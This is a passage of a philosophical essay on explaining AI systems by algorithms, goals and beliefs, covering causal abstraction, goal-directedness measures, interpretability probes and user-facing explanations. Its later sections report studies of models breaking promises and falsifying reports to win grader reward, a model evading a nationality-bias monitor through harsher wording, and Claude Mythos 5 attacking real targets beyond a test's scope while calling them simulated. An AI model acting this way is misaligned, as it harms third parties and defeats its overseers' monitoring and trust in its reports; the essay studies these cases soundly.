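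Errors that arise without an experimenter's intervention are harder to account for. Suppose a trained network treats one mismatched pair as a match but classifies every other pair correctly. An algorithm that checks whether the objects are "the same, *or* that one odd pair" fits the network better than one that checks only whether they are the same, and by its standard the network made no error. This makes it hard to say that the network misrepresents the pair. It is the disjunction problem again, applied to algorithms instead of causes.

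The answer counts as an error only if we prefer the simpler but less accurate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer it. Simple algorithms may predict future behaviour better, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. The tendency to correct is a causal fact that sets a standard the network can fail to meet, much as learning does in Dretske's later theory. Simplicity alone gives only a reason to choose a description, and a reductionist about error needs more than that.

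### Any algorithm in any network

The choice of permitted translations turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that performs it. As in the example above, the interventions use only values that the network and the algorithm can themselves produce. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

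1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite strings of text.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some state would lead the network to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
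5. The network solves the task.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, that a layer never maps two different inputs to the same state. The layer's state therefore identifies the input, and a sufficiently complicated translation can use it to look up what any step of any algorithm would have produced for that input. By the third assumption, there is always a state that yields the answer the algorithm requires after an intervention, so the translation can be built to select that state. The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network because the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce the same values in its first hidden layer, which violates the second assumption.

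Large networks are harder to exempt from this result. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It accounts for interventions and gives each step of the algorithm its own variables, so the reply that defeated Putnam's argument about the rock does not work against it.

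The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's units as they were, the second was a linear map such as a rotation, and the third was a reversible neural network that could be highly non-linear. They scored each map by replacing hidden values with those from another input and counting how often the network then gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

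On the task with two pairs, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer of a trained network than at the earlier layers. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer. The most complex non-linear map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. All three kinds of map stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, probably because even the non-linear map was too small.

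They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one inner step, which recorded the order of the names.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when training was complete.

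A model with random weights does not work out who received the mango. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The hidden states probably preserve the sentence, and the map works out the answer from them. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. The map had learned something about particular names and had not found a step that the model used for names in general.

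The researchers call the resulting choice a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing from a perfect match. Anyone who searches an AI agent's internal activity for its plans faces the same choice.

### Which mappings to allow

There is a good practical reason to limit translations to linear ones. A later layer can easily pick out information that lies along a line in an earlier layer, so a linear map is more likely to find information the network can use. In the Pythia experiments, the linear score also followed the model's own success most closely. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence, but admit they cannot prove the intuition.

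Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols are a known exception. They can use the direction of an activity pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store its position in the sequence, and no linear map separates the two. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a non-linear variable of this kind in a large pretrained language model, so the limit may hold for only some machines.

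A reductionist can accept the linear limit because it restricts mathematical form and does not depend on meaning. The limit excludes the contrived algorithms that the theorem allows, but it does not resolve Shagrir's indeterminacy. The three-band gate can still be read as OR or as AND by grouping its voltages differently, which requires no translation, and it matches each algorithm under every intervention.

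Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept a very permissive definition of implementation and set stricter requirements for explanations. Even a contrived translation gives a researcher real control over the network, so a purely interventionist account has no grounds for rejecting it. But people usually want to know what a machine will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain one fixed list of responses. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by making three checks should also solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down, and if she fails, she did not have the general algorithm.

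Work that Geiger and colleagues cite supports this standard. Locating the variables a language model used to decide whether a price lay between two numbers helped researchers predict its answers when the currency changed. By this standard, the translation that failed on unfamiliar names explains very little.

How a machine generalises and learns is a causal matter, so this standard seems favourable to reduction too, but there are two complications. First, Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations depend on the interests of the people who ask for them, so two engineers with different questions might rightly attribute different algorithms to the same network. Second, someone has to specify which inputs are new cases of the same task. An amount in Turkish lira is a new case of comparing prices only if the symbols stand for money. A reductionist could instead define the task by the outputs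 that training rewards, as Butlin's account of goals suggests, which would make the machine's history part of the explanation.

History of this kind could also distinguish the warehouse robots. Suppose both continue to learn, one from its success at clearing the floor and the other from its success at getting through the door. Turning some middle outputs into high ones would not affect the first robot's success but would improve the second's. Although the two robots respond identically today, training would push them in different directions, and this difference corresponds to the difference between OR and AND.

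The remaining proposal is to decide first what a system's states are about, and then to allow only algorithms whose steps fit those contents. Geiger and colleagues note that this takes more than an interventionist account of explanation. It also requires a theory of content that does not depend on having already chosen the algorithm. Their own suggestion about inner states does not meet this requirement. It derives the content of B₂ from its place in the algorithm, so using that content to choose the algorithm would be circular. Shea's theory may have a milder form of the same problem, because it requires an internal procedure that uses a state's relations to the world.

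Millikan's theory and Dretske's later one are better placed because they start from past successes, or from correlations that shaped learning, which an observer can in principle establish before deciding which algorithm a network runs. But Millikan's theory and Neander's have different implications for the trip to the desk lamp, so a restriction on algorithms would depend on which theory it used. If one of these theories succeeds, content depends on physical and historical facts, and the correct formal description depends partly on content. A reductionist can accept this, but must then give up the idea that an engineer could write down a machine's program first and work out its meaning from the program afterwards.

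## Testing explanations of AI agents by goals and beliefs

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of weights that determine how a language model chooses its actions, and nothing in the file explains what each weight does. People therefore explain what AI agents do mostly by goals and beliefs, and researchers have begun to test these explanations. The simplest tests use only behavioural evidence.

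### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. It defines a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming the system pursues that thing predicts its actions better than chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves one way or the other.

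The hypothesis needs to allow for clumsy mice. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that reaches that level. With two actions, this leaves one adjustable number, the probability p that a cheese-seeking mouse moves towards the cheese. If the real mouse does so in a fraction q of trials, its score is

max over p of [q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] − ln ½.

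The bracket measures how well the hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour, and ln ½ is the same measure for predicting by coin toss. The best choice of p is q.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Accuracy of the hypothesis | Accuracy of a coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| At random | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

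A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

Suppose the charging robot's charger is to the left or the right, always beside a lamp, and the robot always turns to the lamp. It then scores 0.69 for both the goal of reaching the lamp and the goal of reaching the charger. If an experimenter puts the only lit lamp on the side away from the charger in one trial out of ten, the score for the lamp stays at 0.69, but the score for the charger drops to 0.37. An experimenter can therefore use the score to distinguish two goals, provided that someone has thought of both and has arranged trials in which they require different actions.

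MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. An agent may score low because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing. Any agent that acts predictably also gets the top score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. In one of their simulations, an agent had to reach a target region beside a cliff. When they enlarged the region, the agent's score for that goal fell because more ways of behaving now achieved it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent went to the nearest squares of the region, as if it wanted only those squares.

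### What behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. One can always add an untested condition to the goal. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because the best move for each then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

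The point about conditions is the disjunction problem applied to goals. It shows that no finite set of trials will single out one goal, but not that an agent's goal depends on the observer. Although the choice of candidate goals remains open, once the candidates and trials are fixed, everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer, and the charging robot does follow the lamp when the lamp and charger are in different places.

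Beliefs raise a similar problem even when the goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an AI that always does what its internal model of the world implies is best. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the setting where people have observed the AI, and ask what an observer can infer about its choices in a different setting.

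In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for five equally common types of patient. Two types naturally have healthy blood pressure; one of them does well on A, and both do well on B. Of the other three, one does well on either treatment. The AI therefore prefers B. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. The AI's choice then depends on what its model implies about the other three types when their blood pressure is healthy, and the record contains no data on them in that condition.

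| | Types that do well on A | Types that do well on B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the second drug | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| With the second drug, on one possible model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| With the second drug, on another possible model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

Both models fit everything anyone has observed, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In a case like this one, the worst result the data allow for one treatment must beat the best result they allow for the other. B does worst if all three unfamiliar types do badly, which gives 2 of 5. A does best if all three do well, which gives 4 of 5, so the observer cannot rule out A. The unknown part would be smaller if more patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. If that share were more than two-thirds,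 and success rates among healthy patients stayed the same, the observer could rule out A.

This result is harder to dismiss than the argument about cheese, because it holds even when the observer has unlimited data and knows the goal of a perfectly rational agent. It does not show that the AI has no definite beliefs, since the two models might differ in the AI's weights, which somebody could inspect.

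Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an AI agent will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that a goal leaves no recognisable pattern in the weights because so many arrangements of weights can serve it. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim, because it tried only one way of reading a network, from its raw weights, and didn't examine how the network's activity changes with its input.

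### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour and internal activity together in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid, with one symbol for each cell, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 to 15 cells a side, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze. The model attempted ten random grids for each combination, 300 in total, ten times each.

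The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, and none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is modest evidence for a semantic explanation, because the changes rearrange the symbols the model receives without making the task harder or easier. Dennett's red strings likewise had little in common except their meaning.

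In further grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71% against 76%).

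It is unclear whether the model wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. In either case, the word "key" matters. Renaming a variable in the charging robot's program does not change what the robot does, but if the map had called the key a "pebble", the model might well have walked past it. A formal explanation can accommodate this, because "key" and "pebble" are different strings, but explaining why these strings have different effects requires mentioning how people use the words.

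The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. One probe received the model's activity at the end of the prompt, along with the coordinates of a cell, and predicted what the cell contained. It was right for about 75% of cells before the model started its written reasoning, and for about 60% afterwards. The resulting maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but many of the walls were missing.

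Another probe predicted the model's coming moves from its activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activity was better for predicting the next five moves together, though the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid to the choice of the next step.

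Arghal and colleagues also treated the recovered maps as the model's beliefs. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been optimal on the recovered map. On this reading, the model often acted sensibly on false information, like the charging robot on its way to the desk lamp. If the model was acting on the recovered map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, but it predicted them slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions, the recovered maps predicted the moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, so I don't consider the improvement strong evidence.

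Decoding shows that the model's activity contains information about the grid. This meets the first of Harding's proposed criteria for representation but not the second, which is that the system uses the information. A flexible probe may also compute part of the answer itself. On grids 11 cells wide, the flexible probe decoded 76% of cells correctly, compared with only 39% for a linear probe.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the map that the probe read from its activity. They took pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied the model's activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer, did change the move, but that comes close to giving the model the other grid. The map may be spread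 over many layers, as the researchers think, or the probe may have read a by-product that the model does not use. For now, the evidence that this model uses an internal map to choose its moves is correlational.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

When researchers copy activity, they change a vehicle, hoping to change its content. They can also start from the content, by changing what a model has been told or taught. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to separate two goals that normally produce the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues whatever the grader rewards will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

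Højmark and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never how AI models behave, so the trained copies cannot simply imitate described behavior.

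The researchers included two parties because, in earlier trials, models taught about only one had inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that starts writing code in the grader's favourite style may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like that style too. The second explanation no longer works when the documents describe the grader and the users as having conflicting preferences.

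In the main test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The researchers compared an early and a late stage of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. The longer account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

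| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect is the fall to 9%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. So did choices of programming style, where the grader's influence grew during training. When the documents instead contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership, the gap between the two changed comparatively little.

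To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it gave the wrong answer for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, but the error is a reason for caution about small differences. It casts much less doubt on a difference as large as 78 points.

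Training changes the weights, so this intervention changed the vehicle, as does every change to what a person believes. Whether it was also an intervention on content depends on what the effective changes had in common. The documents within each set differed in wording and format. The two sets covered the same subjects in similar forms but differed systematically in who wanted what. The obvious description of the cause is therefore that the model learned what the grader rewards, much as the obvious description of Dennett's red strings was that they were true.

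A simpler formal explanation is still possible. The documents may have linked the word "grader" to one way of acting, and programming tasks may activate that association more strongly in a heavily trained model. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternatives of this sort, including that later models absorb documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. Their conclusions are limited to the kinds of task they tested, and their method does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

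### Asking a model whether its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test had a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

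The model's written reasoning gave a semantic explanation for its attacks, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. If that belief was the reason for the attacks, the model should not attack when it lacks the belief. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of the test in a simulated setting. The model again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

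There are two ways to save the original explanation. Perhaps the model's answer reflected what the question seemed to call for, not what the model believed. Asking a model a question shows what it says, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what their models had learned and observed how the models behaved. Or perhaps the model believed one thing while answering questions and another while carrying out the task. The explanation would then hold, but the model's beliefs would be much less like a person's.

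The replay therefore counts against the model's own explanation, but not against every semantic explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's justifications invalid. A model that pursued its task whether or not anyone was harmed would behave in the same way. So would a model that had learned in training to keep going out of habit and made remarks about simulations as it did so. To distinguish between these two, researchers would have to change what the task required and see whether the attacks stopped when they no longer served it.

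### One result and two explanations

We don't have to choose between semantic and formal explanation to account for any of these experiments. The model's weights and the text it received caused every broken promise, and in principle a calculation would reproduce each one. But nobody could have designed the experiment in terms of weights and calculations. The researchers chose documents for their meaning, and predicted which of two copies of the model would break more promises without knowing which weights would change.

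The strongest evidence would join the two kinds of explanation by finding the state that carries a content and showing that changing it has the effect the content predicts. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic came close to this with another model, Claude Fable 5. Researchers there found internal states that tracked how easily the model could exploit its training environment for reward. When they suppressed a representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This step was missing in the maze, where nobody managed to change a move by changing one layer of the map.

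Such work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain how trained networks work by finding their internal mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it usually explains by representations, though it may sound like causal-formal explanation. Its basic units are "features", a word researchers use both for a pattern of activity (the vehicle) and for what the pattern is about (the content), such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. An explanation that cites a "bridge feature" is therefore partly semantic, even if everything else in it is arithmetic.

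Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour, because researchers learn what a component does largely by changing it and watching the output. They add that a network may have no single correct division into parts, since different divisions suit different purposes. If so, a reductionist cannot expect interpretability to supply one finished formal description to which beliefs and goals reduce.

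### Whether there are beliefs to find

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs and goals definite enough to test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers can usually establish this. They study strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector of such deception requires clear examples of it, and identifying those examples requires claims about what a model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues think such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models there may sometimes be no fact about what the model believes or wants.

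One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

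Role-play is another difficulty, because researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a story that calls for deception. It is then unclear whether the model intends to mislead anyone or is following an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have been honest both times.

The charging robot reads the direction of its charger from one memory cell, so a technician who reads the same cell knows what information the robot is acting on. A language model may have no such cell. The state that produces its answer to "Is this person real?" need not be the state that guides its next action. If the two disagree, there may be no single state that counts as the model's belief.

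The evidence does not show that the model has no beliefs at all. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend placing a model in closely related situations and changing what it has reason to believe, which is roughly what Højmark and colleagues did. Attributing a belief to the model helps explain its behaviour if the behaviour follows that change across many tasks. But when its answers and actions are inconsistent, as in the replay, "believes" does not distinguish what the model says from what it acts on.

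In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. This requires finding the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, not just a state for "hot" or "outside". His main challenge to the field is *thought logging*, building a tool that would keep a running record of a system's relevant attitudes.

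In the maze, a probe that recovers "the goal is in the top corner" has recovered something like a proposition. But a probe that only reads the state cannot determine whether the model believes the proposition, wants it to be true or is merely considering it, because that depends on what the state goes on to cause. For the replay, a reliable log would be far more useful than the model's own account, because it could show whether the model had registered that the target was real, and so whether it acted despite that belief or without it.

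A thought log would also matter for reduction, because the tool that writes it would need rules that lead from internal activity to attitudes. These rules would be bridge laws of the kind that derivation requires, though perhaps for one model only. To decide whether to log a state in the charging robot as "charger to the left" or "lamp to the left", the tool's makers would have to choose between Millikan's theory and Neander's, and even full access to the robot's memory would not settle that choice.

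## What the choice of explanation changes for users and for responsibility

Most people affected by a machine's decisions never see its internal states. A prisoner whose parole depends on a program's risk score mainly wants to know whether the score was justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even if it leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the machine.

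### When an explanation by goals is enough

Zerilli holds that such an explanation must have an intentional structure, meaning it must cite what the system in effect believes and wants. It must also track the system's behaviour, so that someone who knows the explanation can predict new decisions much better than chance. It need not show that a decision was good, but it should let someone who knows the relevant standards, such as those of fair sentencing, judge whether it was.

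He first argues that a machine that takes over a person's job should normally be held to the same standard of explanation as the person. When a council bans tall buildings, people accept the explanation that most councillors wanted to protect the local parks and believed the ban would do so. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains, even though brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks.

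His other argument, which does not depend on the comparison with people, is that the prisoner can understand a brief explanation, whereas a full list of the network's calculations would obscure the point. Predictions can then be used to check whether the brief explanation cites the factors that really affected the score. Prediction alone is not enough, because a perfect simulation of the network would predict every score without showing anyone why the network produced it.

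Zerilli's example is a network that uses 80 variables to give prisoners a risk score. Suppose researchers summarise what it has learned in a few rules, one of which gives a high score to anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone can then predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence rates 7. If another rule linked a Hispanic background to high risk, a Hispanic prisoner could challenge their score without knowing the network's weights.

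An image classifier used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. The explanation "it believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, predicts further mistakes and shows that the classifications were unjustified. The explanation "its output depends on snow in the picture" does the same without mentioning belief. Zerilli accepts that explanations of this second kind would work as well, so his argument supports brief, predictive explanations in general and gives semantic ones no special status.

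Prediction is also a weaker check on an explanation than he suggests. He discusses a risk tool that is not given a prisoner's race but uses age and criminal history, which correlate with it. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well, and he calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable. On an interventionist view, it names the wrong cause, because changing a prisoner's recorded race would not change the score.

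Zerilli himself lists cases that call for a deeper explanation, at the level of the system's design:

- The explanation by goals and beliefs does not predict the system reliably.
- The system is so simple that what it does hardly resembles a decision.
- People know the system's reason but cannot tell what to make of it. One system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.
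- The system has malfunctioned and someone has to repair it.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the parity argument by denying that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. A judge who gives her reasons for granting bail has some incentive to follow them in the next case, because lawyers will quote them back to her, but a summary that researchers fit to a network afterwards does not change the network. This is a good objection to parity, though it does not address the argument from brevity and prediction.

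*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that someone who explains a decision by reasons should be able to answer normative questions about the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. According to the paper, black-box models do not meet these conditions. It recommends treating the output of explanation tools as causal explanations, because users who mistake it for reasons may come to rely on the system too much.

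Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers he had in mind, but not safe for current agents, such as the version of o3 that usually broke its promise to a supervisor. One would have to test explanations of these agents against their behavior and give little weight to what they say about themselves.

### What people ask for and accept

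People readily explain machines by goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above. There were 14 scenes, and each person saw seven. The instructions called the blue car "self-driving" for half of the participants and simply a "car" for the rest. Participants described what it did and then answered three further questions:

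- Why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal? (teleological)
- How did the scene influence it to take them? (mechanistic)
- What changes to the scene would make it act differently? (counterfactual)

Another 382 people rated the 986 usable answers to these three questions on five-point scales. They rated teleological and mechanistic explanations slightly higher than counterfactual ones (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought the explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer was answering. Even among the 361 plain descriptions, 138 mentioned a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross. The same person rated both an explanation's quality and its reference to goals, so part of the link may come from the rater's good overall impression of the explanation.

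Whether the writers thought they were explaining a self-driving car made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much their explanations referred to goals. Gyevnar and colleagues infer that there is no penalty for describing a machine in terms of goals. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so no rater judged an explanation as one of a human driver.

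Earlier studies found that users preferred counterfactual explanations. In one, a simple program decided whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, and people liked being told that the drinker would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol instead of five. Such explanations also helped users predict a system's decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether their explanations helped with prediction, so the ones their participants liked best may not be the most useful.

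*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies explanations that software derives from an agent's own program. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent has a tree of goals, with the ways to reach each goal and the conditions under which each way is available. Suppose an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the contrastive answer has two parts: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

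Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that contrastive explanations hardly grew as full explanations increased beyond about ten parts. He then collected 161 survey responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently about trust. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. All three groups considered three situations with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone.

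When participants later compared the two types, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The group that read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than the group that read full ones. Median trust out of 5 was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who read no explanation. In two situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Any single result is uncertain because each group had about 35 people and the study made many comparisons.

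Both types of explanation came from the same goal tree, so the difference in trust cannot be due to one type being true and the other false. The group with more information trusted the system less. In the driving study, nobody checked the explanations against any car's software. Neither study therefore gives a reason to treat user satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is true.

Most people would be satisfied to hear that the charging robot "went to the lamp because it wanted to recharge", but they would not learn that it will drive to any bright lamp. The explanation that it "drives towards the last bright lamp it detected" is less natural, but someone who read it might move a desk lamp out of the way.

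Explanations can also mislead people about who is responsible. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns that explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for a decision go unexamined. Gyevnar and colleagues add that after a crash, a company could describe what the car "wanted" to draw attention away from the car's designers.

### Whose reasons and whose goals

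People usually blame someone for actions he took for a reason, so it matters whether a machine can have reasons of its own. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, makes this the test of autonomy in the ethical sense, which differs from the engineering and biological senses. Behaviour is autonomous if it can be explained both by a mechanism, such as a circuit running an algorithm, and by reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only a mechanical explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both kinds.

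Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely talk to it this way, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to deduce everything it does. Malcolm thought that a complete mechanical explanation would leave no room for a purposive one, whereas Hooker holds that an agent's behavior must be explainable in both ways.

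Hooker then argues that truly autonomous machines are ethical. In his view, the reasons for an action have to be coherent, and someone who lies because it is convenient is in effect adopting a policy for everyone. If everyone followed it, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient. Hooker concludes that such reasons cannot explain the behaviour, which is therefore not an action. This is hard to accept, because a swindler's desire for money and his belief that a widow trusts him do explain why he lies to her, and the police can use them to predict his next move. Hooker's argument shows at most that these reasons do not justify the lie.

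Another weakness of the conversation about rust as evidence is that a machine may give reasons that do not guide what it does, as the replay of Claude Mythos 5's attacks suggested.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes reasons *why* someone does something from reasons *for which* he does it, which Hooker's example conflates. Oversleeping may be a reason why someone missed a lecture without being a reason for which he missed it. A robot's program and surroundings, its structuring and triggering causes, are reasons why it behaves as it does. They leave open whether it can act in light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. The rust could explain why the dishes are dirty even if the robot never took anything to count in favour of leaving them. Sandis (2020), in *AI Intelligibility & Rights to Explanation*, opposed the usual view that a right to an explanation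 is about disclosing the algorithms behind a decision.

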